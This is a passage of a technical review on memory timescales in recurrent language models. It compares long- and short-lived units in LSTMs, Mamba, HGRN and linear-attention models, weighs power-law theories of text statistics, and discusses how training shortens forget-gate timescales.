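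The information could instead survive by passing among short-lived units, or as small remainders spread across many of them. One could test this by ablating the units with the longest gate timescales and repeating the test with shortened context. If these units carry the distant information, the ablated model should benefit much less from words more than 50 positions back.

*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, by Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), offers separate evidence that memory becomes more selective with distance. They trained a single-layer, 256-unit LSTM on Penn Treebank. For each delay, they calculated how much a small change in an earlier word's embedding would change the current cell states, and averaged the result over the text. The influence fell sharply over about the first five words, but some remained after more than 20.

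They then used singular value decomposition to separate the influence into independent directions, each a combination of the numbers representing the word. The strongest direction faded more slowly than the total. At a delay of 29 words, it made up 16 per cent of the remaining influence, measured as the sum of the singular values. Each word was represented by 64 numbers, so the strongest direction would have made up less than 2 per cent if the influence had been spread evenly. The network had lost most of what it received about a word, but it had kept some features much better than others.

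## Do newer recurrent language models also have few long-timescale units?

The newer recurrent language models that researchers have examined also contain both short-timescale and long-timescale parts, but the long-timescale part is not always small. It makes up a minority of the channels in Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. A single-layer model from 2026 has fifteen memory heads, and nine of them are slower ones. No published study appears to have applied Chien and colleagues' context swap to these models, so any comparison with LSTMs, where long-timescale units made up under 15 per cent of the total, is approximate.

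### Why timescales are easier to read in newer models

*Gated linear recurrences* and *state-space models* store numbers and shrink them at each token, as an LSTM does. The main difference is that an LSTM computes each forget gate, which controls the shrinking, partly from the outputs of all the layer's units at the previous token. In most newer designs, the decay is either fixed or depends only on the layer's current input, so a computer can process a whole training text in parallel. Each *channel* (one stored number or a group of them) or each *head* (a larger block of numbers) has its own decay.

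This also removes the main reason a context swap and a gate reading can give different results. If a layer receives the same input after two different openings, its decays and new content are the same in both runs, so the decays alone determine how fast the difference fades. In a stacked model, this applies to the first layer, after a short delay if the layer also mixes neighboring tokens. The input to higher layers comes from the layers below and may still reflect the opening, so their channels can still relay information they don't store.

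### Forget gates with and without a lower bound

Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, built a gated linear recurrence, HGRN, that forces its upper layers to forget more slowly. The decay of each channel is

λ_t = γ + (1 - γ) μ_t

where μ_t is an ordinary gate between 0 and 1, computed from the input, and γ is a lower bound. If γ is 0.9, the channel keeps at least 90 per cent of its state at every token. The model learns a separate γ for each channel in each layer, but the design makes it 0 in the first layer and increases it from layer to layer.

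Qin and colleagues trained a six-layer version with about 46 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared its forget gates with those of the same model without lower bounds and of the *linear recurrent unit* (LRU), whose decays are fixed after training. The table shows each layer's median gate value and, in brackets, the equivalent timescale T in tokens.

| Layer | HGRN | HGRN without lower bounds | LRU |
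|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 (1.3) | 0.50 (1.4) | 0.72 (3.0) |
| 2 | 0.52 (1.5) | 0.55 (1.7) | 0.75 (3.5) |
| 3 | 0.57 (1.8) | 0.56 (1.7) | 0.76 (3.6) |
| 4 | 0.64 (2.2) | 0.55 (1.7) | 0.78 (4.0) |
| 5 | 0.80 (4.5) | 0.63 (2.2) | 0.77 (3.8) |
| 6 | 0.98 (49.5) | 0.67 (2.5) | 0.79 (4.2) |

Without lower bounds, the gates look much like those of an LSTM with mostly short timescales. Their values rise slightly towards the top layer, but even there the median corresponds to a timescale of only 2.5 tokens. A median can't show whether a few channels have much longer timescales, and the published averages don't show what share of channels do.

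The LRU figures are easier to interpret because each channel's decay is the same at every token. In every layer, at least half the channels have a timescale of about 4 tokens or less. The usual LRU setup starts training with decays close to 1, so if Qin and colleagues followed it, training must have shortened many of the timescales.

With lower bounds, half of the gate values in the top layer are 0.98 or higher, so long retention is no longer rare there. The median combines values from all channels and tokens, so half the channels don't necessarily have long timescales. The mean gate value in that layer is 0.91, which gives a T of 10.6, about a fifth of the T from the median.

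The longer retention improved perplexity only slightly, from 24.71 to 24.14 on the validation text. The gain depended on where the long-lived channels were. Perplexity was 24.60 when the bounds had no fixed order across layers and 24.63 when they decreased towards the top, both close to the result without bounds. The bounds mattered much more on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tests of long sequences. Without them, the model had no score on two tests and did worse on the other four.

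Higher average gate values don't necessarily make a better language model. The LRU's were higher in every layer than those of HGRN without bounds, but its validation perplexity was worse, at 29.86. (One sentence in the study swaps the two models' scores, but its results tables show which is which.) Qin and colleagues conclude that it helps to choose what to keep according to the input. The two designs also differ in other ways, but a test on HGRN itself supports the conclusion, because its perplexity rose to 27.70 when they removed the input-dependent gate and left only fixed decays.

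### Local and global channels in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model in which the decay is

f_t = e^(AΔ_t)

where A is a learned negative number and Δ_t is a positive number computed from the current input. A small Δ_t preserves the state and adds almost nothing new, while a large one erases more and writes more. If Δ_t stays constant, the timescale is T = 1/(|A|Δ), so a channel can retain information for a long time by largely ignoring most tokens.

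*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) measured how far back a Mamba layer draws information from. It averaged the distance to earlier tokens, weighting each token by how strongly it contributed to the last output. With constant decay and a long text, this average is about T - 0.5, close to the gate timescale T. In practice it also depends on how strongly the layer writes each token into its state and how it reads that state.

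They trained 80-million-parameter models on WikiText-103 with different context lengths. When they tested the models on longer texts, the average distance increased but fell rapidly as a share of the text's length. They attribute this to decays that suit the training length but become too strong over longer texts, because each additional token shrinks the state again.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also found that layers differ in how far back they reach. In a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters, trained to find a five-digit code in a long text, layers 16 and 17 reached furthest, while most of the others relied on nearby text. However, these measurements average over all the channels in a layer, so a layer could contain a few channels with very long memory and still appear local.

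In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined individual channels in a Mamba model of the same size, trained on ordinary text. They plotted how much each token contributed to later outputs across a 2,000-token sequence, the length used in training. Most channels were *local*, with a reach much shorter than the sequence, while others were *global* and reached across nearly all of it. Of five channels sampled from layer 12, three were local and two were global, so both kinds occur within the same layer.

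That sample is too small to estimate the share of global channels, and Ye and colleagues don't report one. The share would also depend heavily on their definition. They classify a channel as global if the fraction of its initial state that survives the training length is above a cut-off. For a channel with constant decay, a cut-off θ over L tokens corresponds to a timescale of

T = L / ln(1/θ)

They chose a different cut-off for each of three larger models, picking the one that gave the best average accuracy on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks. Zamba2 is a hybrid that also contains attention layers.

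| Model | Training length (tokens) | Cut-off for a global channel | Equivalent T (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10^-30 | 29 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 | 10^-5 | 347 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 668 |

A channel in Mamba-1.4B can therefore count as global even if almost nothing of its first token remains after 2,000 tokens. In Mamba2-1.3B, a channel with a T of 500 would count as local. Chien and colleagues' threshold of 7 words for an LSTM corresponds to a T of about 10, so many of Mamba's local channels might count as long-timescale units by that standard.

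There is some evidence that the global channels matter for long texts. Ye and colleagues changed only those channels, without retraining the models, so that they skipped tokens with a small Δ_t and their state neither decayed nor took in new content at those tokens. On books from the PG-19 collection, the perplexity of the unmodified models rose above 40 beyond 10,000 tokens, while that of the modified models stayed below 20 up to 60,000 tokens.

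The exact boundary between local and global channels seems to matter less. On LongBench-E, the change raised Mamba2-1.3B's average accuracy from 8.21 to 17.34 per cent with the best cut-off, and to at least 14.87 per cent with every other cut-off tested, from an equivalent T of 174 to 772. Slower decay in the global channels therefore helps with texts longer than those used in training, but measuring how much the models rely on those channels for shorter texts would require an ablation.

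### Fast and slow memory heads in a single-layer model

In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model with two forms of memory. One is a list of 2,496 numbers that the model updates at every token. The other is 15 memory heads, each of which stores a 128-by-256 table of numbers. At each token, the model writes a *value* to each table under a *key*, and a later query similar to the key can retrieve the value.

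Each head has its own decay, and Wang multiplied the decays along held-out text to find the lag at which 1/e of the original content would remain. Wang calls this lag a half-life, but it corresponds to T in this report's notation. Six heads had a T of 1 to 3 tokens, and nine had a T of 5 to 322 tokens. The heads all have the same design, so the differences emerged in training.

The two groups are not especially far apart, since one ends at 3 tokens and the other begins at 5. A head with a T of 5 loses half its content in about 3.5 tokens, well short of the 7-word threshold for LSTM units, so the nine slower heads may not all be long-lived by that standard.

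The decays in Wang's model depend partly on the previous state, unlike those in most newer models. The timescales also omit forgetting caused by the model's *delta rule*, which subtracts what the memory currently returns for a key before writing the new value. An item can therefore disappear when the model writes something else under a similar key, even if the head's decay is very slow.

The list of 2,496 numbers is closer to the state of an LSTM, but Wang measured the memory of the whole list, not of each number. States 1,500 tokens apart still had a similarity near 0.65, mostly because of a constant component that favors common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. After Wang subtracted the average state of each sequence, the similarity was 0.31 between adjacent tokens and almost zero by 256 tokens. Wang estimates that the content in this list lasts for tens of tokens.

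A version without memory heads had a perplexity of 23.51, compared with 18.06 for the full model, even though its list of numbers was longer, at 3,184. This suggests that the heads are useful as a group. But Wang did not ablate the slow heads separately, so we don't know whether the model relies on their long retention. The results also come from a single training run.

### Memory in models trained to copy

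In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained single-layer models to read 4,096 random tokens and then reproduce them in order, a task that strongly rewards long memory. Each model had eight heads, and each head stored a table of 128 by 128 numbers. Some models had one decay per head, while others had one per *key channel*, which is a row of 128 numbers in the table.

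Each channel's half-life was calculated from the geometric mean of its decays, whereas Mahto and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for LSTM gates. In the models with a separate decay for each channel, the half-lives fell into two groups, with almost none in between.

| Model | Decay set for each | Half-life under one token | Copying accuracy | Accuracy with decay switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
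| Gated linear attention, channel version | Key channel | 30.7% of channels | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Key channel | 43.7% of channels | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Gated linear attention, head version | Head | None | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Head | None | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The short-lived channels lost almost all of their state at each token. Nearly all the others kept at least 95.8 per cent of their state over 4,096 updates, a half-life of at least 66,000 tokens. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of channels were in between. In contrast, the word-level LSTM that Chien and colleagues measured had many units with intermediate timescales.

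Most channels in both channel-based models were long-lived, as one would expect from the task, because random tokens can't be guessed from their neighbors. The large share of short-lived channels is more surprising. Lindqvist and Orvieto regard these channels as a failure to learn long retention, since they waste memory that the models could have used for copying. Two models with no decay were the most accurate, at 91.4 and 90.4 per cent.

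Even so, the trained channel-based models depended on their short-lived channels. When Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off all decay without retraining, accuracy fell in both models, almost to zero in Kimi Delta Attention. The head-based models were unaffected because they had already learned to use almost no decay. Each result comes from a single training run.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a DeltaNet language model of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text. DeltaNet uses the delta rule but has no decay. When they gave the model a 4,096-token passage twice in a row, it predicted about 50 per cent of the repeated tokens correctly, hardly better than when it had not seen the passage before. After further training on copying, it predicted 99.8 per cent correctly with the same amount of memory.

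The extra training lowered the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent when there was no earlier copy to draw on. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text does little to train this kind of recall. In their sample, only 1.7 per cent of tokens completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same context.

### How far the LSTM pattern carries over

Language models with a separate decay for each channel and no lower bound on it match the LSTM pattern most closely. In the LRU, at least half the channels are short-lived, and in Mamba most channels are local. The gates of HGRN without lower bounds are consistent with the same pattern. By contrast, the models trained to copy have mostly long-lived parts, and slow gates become common in the top layer of HGRN when the design requires them. Gated recurrent models therefore do not always have few long-lived parts. The share depends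 on the task and the architecture, and designers can also choose the spread of decays directly.

These comparisons treat very different things as if they were equivalent:

| Model | Item | Numbers stored per item | What is known about long-lived items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Unit | 1 | Under 15% of units in the models measured |
| LRU | Channel | 1 complex number | At most half have a T above about 4 tokens |
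| Mamba | Channel | Several, each with its own decay | A minority are global; no figure |
| Wang's single-layer model | Head | 32,768 | 9 of 15 have a T of 5 to 322 tokens |
| Channel-based copying models | Key channel | 128 | About 56% and 69% keep nearly everything |
| Head-based copying models | Head | 16,384 | All 8 have half-lives of about 10,000 tokens or more |

A model with eight heads can't have 5 per cent of them long-lived, because a single head is already 12.5 per cent. Each head also applies the same decay to thousands of numbers. If only a few of those numbers need to last, the whole head must either forget slowly or lose them, so a small long-lived minority might be impossible even if the task required one.

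The items may also have different functions. An LSTM uses the same units to remember earlier text and to process the current words. Mamba and the models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained have a separate short *convolution* that mixes each token with its immediate neighbors before it enters the recurrent memory. The convolution can handle some of the local information for which an LSTM needs short-lived units. Two models could therefore retain the same information about distant text and still have very different shares of long-lived parts.

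## Do the statistics of language call for only a few long-timescale units?

The next word usually depends more on nearby words than on distant ones, so a language model might need many short-lived units and only a few long-lived ones. Mahto and colleagues used this idea to predict how an LSTM's timescales should be distributed. Their results support a wide spread of timescales, with most units at the short end. The size of the long-lived group is much less certain, because it varies from about 3 per cent of units to more than half under different reasonable assumptions.

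### How dependence falls with distance in text

The prediction starts from a measurement by Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*. They used *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one symbol provides about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols. P(x,y) is the probability of finding x and y a given distance apart, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if they were independent. If symbols at that distance are independent, the mutual information is zero.

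Lin and Tegmark's samples included English Wikipedia, French text and articles from the magazine *Slate*. In all three, the mutual information between two characters fell roughly as a power law, t^(-d), where t is the distance between them and d is a constant. Mahto and colleagues, however, apply the result to words.

A power law falls far more slowly over long distances than an exponential. If d is 0.5, doubling the distance divides the information by 1.4, whether the distance goes from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. Exponential decay with a T of 10 divides it by 1.6 in the first case and by more than 10^21 in the second.

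Lin and Tegmark proved that a *Markov process*, where each symbol depends only on the one before it, cannot produce a power law. Each step weakens the dependence by a roughly constant factor, so the information falls exponentially with distance. A *context-free grammar*, which builds text as a tree by repeatedly replacing one symbol with several, can produce a power law. Two characters at distance t typically have a common ancestor about log t levels up the tree. If each level weakens the dependence by a constant factor, the total weakening over log t levels is a power of t.

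This explanation may not hold for real syntax. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) finds that information between part-of-speech tags fits a power law better than an exponential, but that syntax trees do not meet the condition the explanation requires.

The power law is also in doubt for some texts. In Lin and Tegmark's samples, much of the long-range information seemed to come from markup in Wikipedia and from poems in the French text. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result but found that information hardly changed at distances beyond about 10 characters in Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* text came from the Penn Treebank, which Mahto and colleagues used to train their main model.

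Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, found that mutual information in the WikiText-2 training text decays exponentially up to a distance of about 10 characters and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3 between about 50 and 1,000 characters. The validation text had no such power law, and Shen found a similar mismatch between the training and validation texts of Penn Treebank.

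### How a mixture of exponentials becomes a power law

The memory of a unit with a constant forget gate decays exponentially, so a single unit can't follow a power law. But a layer has hundreds of units, and their timescales can differ. Shortly after a word, most units still retain some information about it. Later, only the slow units do, so the layer's average memory of the word decays more and more slowly.

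Mahto and colleagues looked for the distribution of timescales P(T) that would make this average a power law:

t^(-d) ∝ ∫ P(T) e^(-t/T) dT

Here and below, the integrals run from zero to infinity. The derivation begins with the definition of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole:

Γ(d) = ∫ u^(d-1) e^(-u) du

The next step is to replace u with t/T, which turns e^(-u) into the decay of a unit with timescale T. The other factors become powers of t and T, and those of t move outside the integral:

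Γ(d) = t^d ∫ T^(-d-1) e^(-t/T) dT

Dividing both sides by Γ(d) t^d leaves the power law on one side and a weighted sum of exponential decays on the other:

t^(-d) = (1/Γ(d)) ∫ T^(-d-1) e^(-t/T) dT

The weights T^(-d-1)/Γ(d) are not yet a probability distribution. They grow without limit as T approaches zero, so they can't add up to 1. The cause is that t^(-d) is infinite at a distance of zero. Mahto and colleagues only need distances of at least one word, so they replace t with s + 1 and let s start at zero. The exponential then splits into e^(-1/T) and e^(-s/T), and the first part joins the weights:

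(s + 1)^(-d) = ∫ P(T) e^(-s/T) dT, with P(T) = T^(-d-1) e^(-1/T) / Γ(d)

This P(T) is an *inverse gamma distribution* with scale 1 and shape d, which is also the exponent of the power law. The factor e^(-1/T) makes timescales far below one token very rare, and T^(-d-1) makes long timescales increasingly rare. When dependence in the text falls more slowly, d is smaller and the layer should have more long-timescale units.

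With a finite number of units, the match holds only over a limited range. Far beyond the longest timescale in the layer, the slowest unit dominates the average, which then decays exponentially.

### The timescales of trained models

To test the prediction, Mahto and colleagues compared the gate timescales of their ordinary Penn Treebank LSTM with inverse gamma distributions that had different shape parameters. They measured the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found that a shape parameter of 1.4 fitted best.

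As a control, they generated a text of the same size from the frequencies of word pairs in Penn Treebank, so that each word depended only on the one before it. They then trained a model of the same design on this text. A narrow Gaussian centered on 0.5 tokens fitted the model's timescales better than an inverse gamma distribution did. A unit with a timescale of 0.5 tokens keeps only 14 per cent of its state from one token to the next.

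The control is good evidence that the training text influences the timescales, because the architecture and training procedure were the same. It is weaker evidence for the power law, because the generated text contained no direct dependency longer than one word. A text whose dependencies fade exponentially over ten words, for example, would have been a closer comparison.

The choice of distributions also limits what we can conclude from the fit. The Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.1 tokens, so it would fit badly for any model whose units had clearly different timescales. Mahto and colleagues did not test any other skewed distribution, such as a log-normal, which might fit equally well.

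The formula gives the share of long-timescale units for each shape. The percentages and medians in this table are calculations, not measurements.

| Shape | Origin of the shape | Median T (tokens) | Units with T above 10 | Units with T above 20 | Units with T above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Best fit to the model trained on Penn Treebank | 0.9 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.56 | Best performance when imposed on a model | 3.6 | 30% | 21% | 8.5% |
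| 0.3 | Exponent that Shen measured in WikiText-2 | 14 | 55% | 45% | 28% |

If the theory held exactly, the shape in a well-trained model would equal the exponent of its text. Shen's exponent is far below 1.4. Measuring distance in characters instead of words doesn't explain the difference, because changing the unit rescales a power law without altering its exponent.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.3 implies that more than half the units have a T above 10, roughly equivalent to the 7-word threshold that Chien and colleagues used. The derivation predicts a minority above that level only if the exponent is greater than about 0.34. The power law therefore explains why timescales should be spread out, but it doesn't guarantee that long ones are rare.

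### What happened when researchers imposed the distribution

In their multi-timescale model, Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases in only the first two layers. They gave half the units in the first layer a timescale of 3 tokens and the other half 4, because that layer worked best with short timescales. For the 1,150 units of the second layer, they drew timescales from an inverse gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.56. About 80 per cent of these were below 20 tokens, and the longest were in the thousands. They trained the third layer normally because assigning timescales to it had made no difference.

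They also set each input-gate bias to the negative of the forget-gate bias, which keeps the input gate near 1 - f, in line with Tallec and Ollivier's argument.

The table gives the perplexity of this model and of the ordinary LSTM, with words grouped by how often they occur in the training text.

| Occurrences in training text | Penn Treebank: ordinary | Penn Treebank: multi-timescale | WikiText-2: ordinary | WikiText-2: multi-timescale |
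|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | 49.70 | 48.52 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | 320.59 | 308.43 |
| Under 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | 4,631.08 | 4,318.72 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | 69.88 | 68.08 |

Perplexity fell by slightly less than 3 per cent overall and by about 7 per cent for the rarest words, but it hardly changed for the most common words. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that LSTMs use more distant context to predict rare words.

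The gain is small but probably not due to chance variation between training runs. Over five runs, the average perplexity fell from 61.64 to 59.63 on Penn Treebank and from 70.23 to 68.33 on WikiText-2, with standard errors of at most 0.28. When Mahto and colleagues retrained both models with the older software that Merity and colleagues had used, perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 58.98 to 57.58. In that test, perplexity on the most common words rose slightly, from 6.59 to 6.79.

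These results suggest that ordinary training produces fewer long-timescale units than would be best for prediction. Even so, such units remain a minority in the improved model. By calculation, about 340 of the 2,300 units in the first and second layers (15 per cent) have an assigned T above 10, all of them in the second layer.

It is less clear that the inverse gamma distribution caused the improvement. The ordinary LSTM started training with biases close to zero, which corresponds to a T of about 1.4 tokens, and may not have easily developed longer timescales from there. Any method of adding slow units might have helped. A fairer test would compare the multi-timescale model with one that has the same number of long-timescale units but a different distribution of timescales.

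Mahto and colleagues took the type of distribution from the theory, but they chose its shape parameter, 0.56, by trying several values and keeping the one that performed best. This parameter determines how many units are long-lived.

A multi-timescale LSTM also outperformed an ordinary one on Dyck-2, an artificial language made of two types of bracket. Its sequences contain up to 200 symbols, and the distance between matching brackets follows a power law up to that limit. The model has to predict which closing brackets could come next, and a sequence counts as correct only if every prediction is right. An ordinary LSTM with one layer of 256 units got 91.66 per cent of test sequences right, while a multi-timescale version with a shape parameter of 1.5 got 93.82 per cent. Most of the gain came from sequences in which some matching brackets were more than 75 symbols apart.

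Yet a shape of 1.5 gives a layer of this size only about six units with a T above 10 and, on average, fewer than one above 75. The assigned decay alone can't explain how the model retains information about such distant brackets. The fixed bias only partly determines the forget gate's value, and the trained weights can hold the gate closer to 1 while a bracket remains open. The improvement therefore shows that the biases helped, but not that the assigned timescales match the distances between brackets.

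A 2020 study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Mahto and colleagues, used multi-timescale LSTMs to predict brain responses to natural speech and to estimate the processing timescales of different brain regions.

### Why mutual information is not the same as memory

The derivation assumes that a network's memory should fade at the same rate as mutual information, which need not be true. In one Markov process that Lin and Tegmark plot, the mutual information between two symbols falls by a factor of e for every six symbols of distance between them, so symbols several steps apart are still informative about each other. But a perfect predictor needs only the latest symbol, because earlier ones add nothing once the latest is known.

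Mutual information measures how much information a distant word alone gives about the current word, but a language model benefits only from what the distant word adds to the text in between. If nearby words already provide most of that information, the model needs less long-term memory than the power law suggests.

The error can also be in the opposite direction, because several distant words may be informative together even if each reveals little alone. *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling* reports that dependence among many tokens can't be broken down into dependence between pairs. Its abstract also relates a model's ability to handle long contexts to the size of the state that stores its history, and a distribution of timescales does not capture that size.

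Even for pairs of words, the appropriate exponent is uncertain. In Lin and Tegmark's proof, the effect of one symbol on the probability of another falls as λ^t, where λ is below 1, but mutual information falls as λ^(2t), because information is proportional to the square of the effect when the effect is weak. If memory should follow the effect instead of the information, the exponent for WikiText-2 would be 0.15 rather than 0.3, and the theory would require even more long-timescale units.

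### Why the number of units depends on their weights

The derivation also averages over all units equally, but a trained network can give some units far more influence than others. One slow unit with a large output weight can contribute as much as ten with small weights, so the power law constrains the combined influence of the slow units but not their number.

The multi-timescale model does not even store a new word equally in every unit. Because the input gate is near 1 - f, a unit with a T of 100 takes in only about 1 per cent of a new item. Including this factor in the average changes the decay from (s + 1)^(-d) to

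(s + 1)^(-d) - (s + 2)^(-d)

At long distances, this falls with an exponent of d + 1. With a shape of 0.56, the average trace of a word would fade with an exponent of about 1.56 unless later weights amplified the slow units. This calculation again assumes constant gates, and training can change both the gates and the output weights. Even so, the best shape for the model cannot be read as an estimate of the exponent in language.

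A network could also follow a power law without a mixture of timescales. *Slower is Better* (2021) proposes an LSTM with a forget gate that makes each unit's state decay as a power law, at a rate the model learns. The paper reports that this LSTM outperforms an ordinary one on language modeling and other tasks. Such a network would not need a separate group of slow units to match the statistics of language.

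### Which timescales are best when the weights can vary

In *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, Cao (2026) asks how to choose the decays of N channels in current recurrent models so that a weighted sum of them comes as close as possible to a power law. Cao concludes that the timescales should run from one token to the full context length with *geometric spacing*, where each is a constant multiple of the one before, such as 1, 2, 4, 8.

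The largest error then falls exponentially with the number of channels divided by roughly the logarithm of the context length, so covering a much longer context takes only a few more channels. With decay rates at equal intervals, the divisor is the square root of the context length, so long contexts need many more channels.

Cao's preprint defines p_k as a decay rate, but its theorem gives geometric spacing only if p_k is the logarithm of a rate. The algorithms use p_k as a logarithm, so the intended spacing is clearly geometric.

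Geometric spacing calls for far more slow channels than the inverse gamma distribution. The shares below are calculations for a model with many channels.

| Longest timescale (tokens) | Channels with T above 10 | Channels with T above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 46% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 70% | 61% |

The two results are compatible because they treat the weights differently. Writing λ for the decay rate 1/T turns the integral that Mahto and colleagues used into

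s^(-β) = (1/Γ(β)) ∫ λ^(β-1) e^(-λs) dλ

where β is the exponent of the power law. *DAMI* (2026), which uses Cao's theorem to support its choice of timescales for memory heads, gives the integral in this form. With geometric spacing, each channel covers an equal step in the logarithm of λ, and its weight is proportional to λ^β. Slow channels are numerous, but each has a small weight. If all weights must be equal, the same power law requires fewer slow channels.

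Text statistics alone can't determine what share of units should be long-lived, because the answer also depends on whether the weights are fixed or allowed to vary. The inverse gamma derivation assumes equal weights, which is a simplification for an LSTM too, since an LSTM can learn its output weights.

Cao's recommendation also assumes that correlations in language follow a power law and that each doubling of the context adds about the same amount of predictive information. Cao shows that the method tolerates moderate departures from the second assumption, but evidence from Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal* casts doubt on the first.

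A fixed set of timescales is partly wasted early in a text. With timescales that run up to 2,048 tokens, half the channels at token 45 have a timescale longer than the text so far. Cao therefore stretches the timescales as the text gets longer, so that the slowest channel's timescale always matches the current length while the fastest stays at one token.

Cao tested the geometric spacing and the stretching together by training pairs of models with 180 million or 440 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven general language benchmarks and on a set of tasks that require finding specific sentences in a long text.

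| Model | General benchmarks: standard | General benchmarks: modified | Retrieval: standard | Retrieval: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180 million | 38.7% | 38.8% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| RWKV-7, 180 million | 39.8% | 40.6% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180 million | 39.1% | 39.8% | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| Mamba-2, 440 million | 42.2% | 42.5% | 24.4% | 28.0% |

Scores on the general benchmarks improved only slightly, as did the perplexity of the multi-timescale LSTM. Retrieval improved greatly in the smaller Mamba-2 model, moderately in the larger one and hardly at all in the other two designs. Having more long-lived channels may therefore help a model find a particular item in a long text, even if it improves the model's predictions little on average.

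Cao also found that most heads in the standard Mamba-2 models had similar, short timescales after training. This resembles the shortage of slow units in ordinary LSTMs, although Cao's measure leaves out the input-dependent Δ_t. The modified models kept a wide range of timescales, but Cao's method starts the timescales evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and forces them to stay in order, so their final spread is weak evidence that geometric spacing suits language.

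## Does the way models are trained keep most units short-lived?

Ordinary LSTM language models often start training with every forget gate near 0.5, which gives each unit a timescale of about 1.4 tokens. Longer timescales then have to develop during training, and several things could prevent this in most units: the low starting point, a weak learning signal from distant tokens, too little training, short training sequences, or text that doesn't require long memory. Experiments have shown that the training text and the choice of optimizer can change timescales. The evidence for the other causes is less direct.

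### Where units start and where they end up

Mahto and colleagues initialized every weight and bias in their ordinary LSTM at random between -1/H and 1/H, where H is the number of units in the layer. In a layer of 1,150 units, every weight and bias therefore starts within 0.001 of zero, so at first the gates hardly respond to the text and all units forget at nearly the same rate.

Mahto and colleagues attribute the trained model's many short timescales to training, which skewed the gates towards them. Under the inverse gamma distribution that best fitted the model, about two-thirds of units have a timescale below the starting value of 1.4 tokens. Training must therefore have shortened those timescales and lengthened the rest, and the low starting value can't explain the shortening.

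It could still limit how many units become long-lived. A unit's bias has to rise from 0 to about 2.25 for a timescale of 10 tokens, and to 4.6 for a timescale of 100. Tallec and Ollivier's 2018 method shortens this journey by choosing the starting biases according to the longest dependency expected in the data, T_max. For each unit, it draws a number u evenly between 1 and T_max - 1 and sets

b_f = ln u, b_i = -ln u

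where b_f and b_i are the biases of the forget and input gates. The forget gate starts at u/(1 + u), which gives a timescale of about u + 0.5 tokens. Timescales are thus spread evenly from about 1.4 tokens up to T_max. With a T_max of 70, about 87 per cent of units would start with a timescale above 10 tokens. Training can then change every bias.

By contrast, the assigned biases in Mahto and colleagues' multi-timescale model stayed fixed during training, so the model's lower perplexity doesn't show whether ordinary training would have kept the slow units slow.

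### Units that started with long memory and lost it

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, tested learned forgetting from the opposite starting point, though in a transformer. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model on web text, with a small added block of units that summarize earlier tokens. Some units keep a running maximum, which indicates whether a feature has occurred, and others keep a running average, which indicates how common it has been. Each unit learned its own forgetting rate, starting from no forgetting.

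Training made every unit forget within a few tokens. The median half-life was about 1.5 tokens, equivalent to a T of about 2.2, and no unit remained close to permanent. Some of these short-lived units responded to a comparative such as "larger" and helped the model predict "than", while others responded to a passive participle and helped it predict "by".

So units can become short-lived even when they start with very long memory. The linear recurrent unit that Qin and colleagues trained may be another example. But the result may not carry over to LSTMs, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve distant tokens, which makes slow units less useful. A running maximum is also poorly suited to permanent storage, because once the feature has occurred, a unit that never forgets stays on for the rest of the text and can't register another occurrence. An LSTM unit can hold an item almost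 unchanged and then erase it at a particular word, so steady forgetting is less useful in an LSTM.

### How the signal about a distant token shrinks

An LSTM learns what to remember by sending error signals back from its predictions to earlier tokens. Suppose that a token n steps back would have improved the current prediction. Along the direct path through a unit's cell state, each forget gate on the way multiplies the signal:

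∂c_t/∂c_(t-n) = f_t × f_(t-1) × … × f_(t-n+1)

If the gate stays at a constant value f, this product is f^n after n tokens, which is also the share of the stored item that survives. At a gate value of 0.5, about a millionth of the signal remains after 20 tokens. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem. Training therefore gives a unit that forgets quickly very little signal about how much retaining information longer would reduce the loss.

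The effect on the forget-gate bias b can be calculated in the same simplified case. A small increase in the bias changes the surviving share at the rate

d(f^n)/db = n f^n (1 - f)

The table gives the values for an item 20 tokens back.

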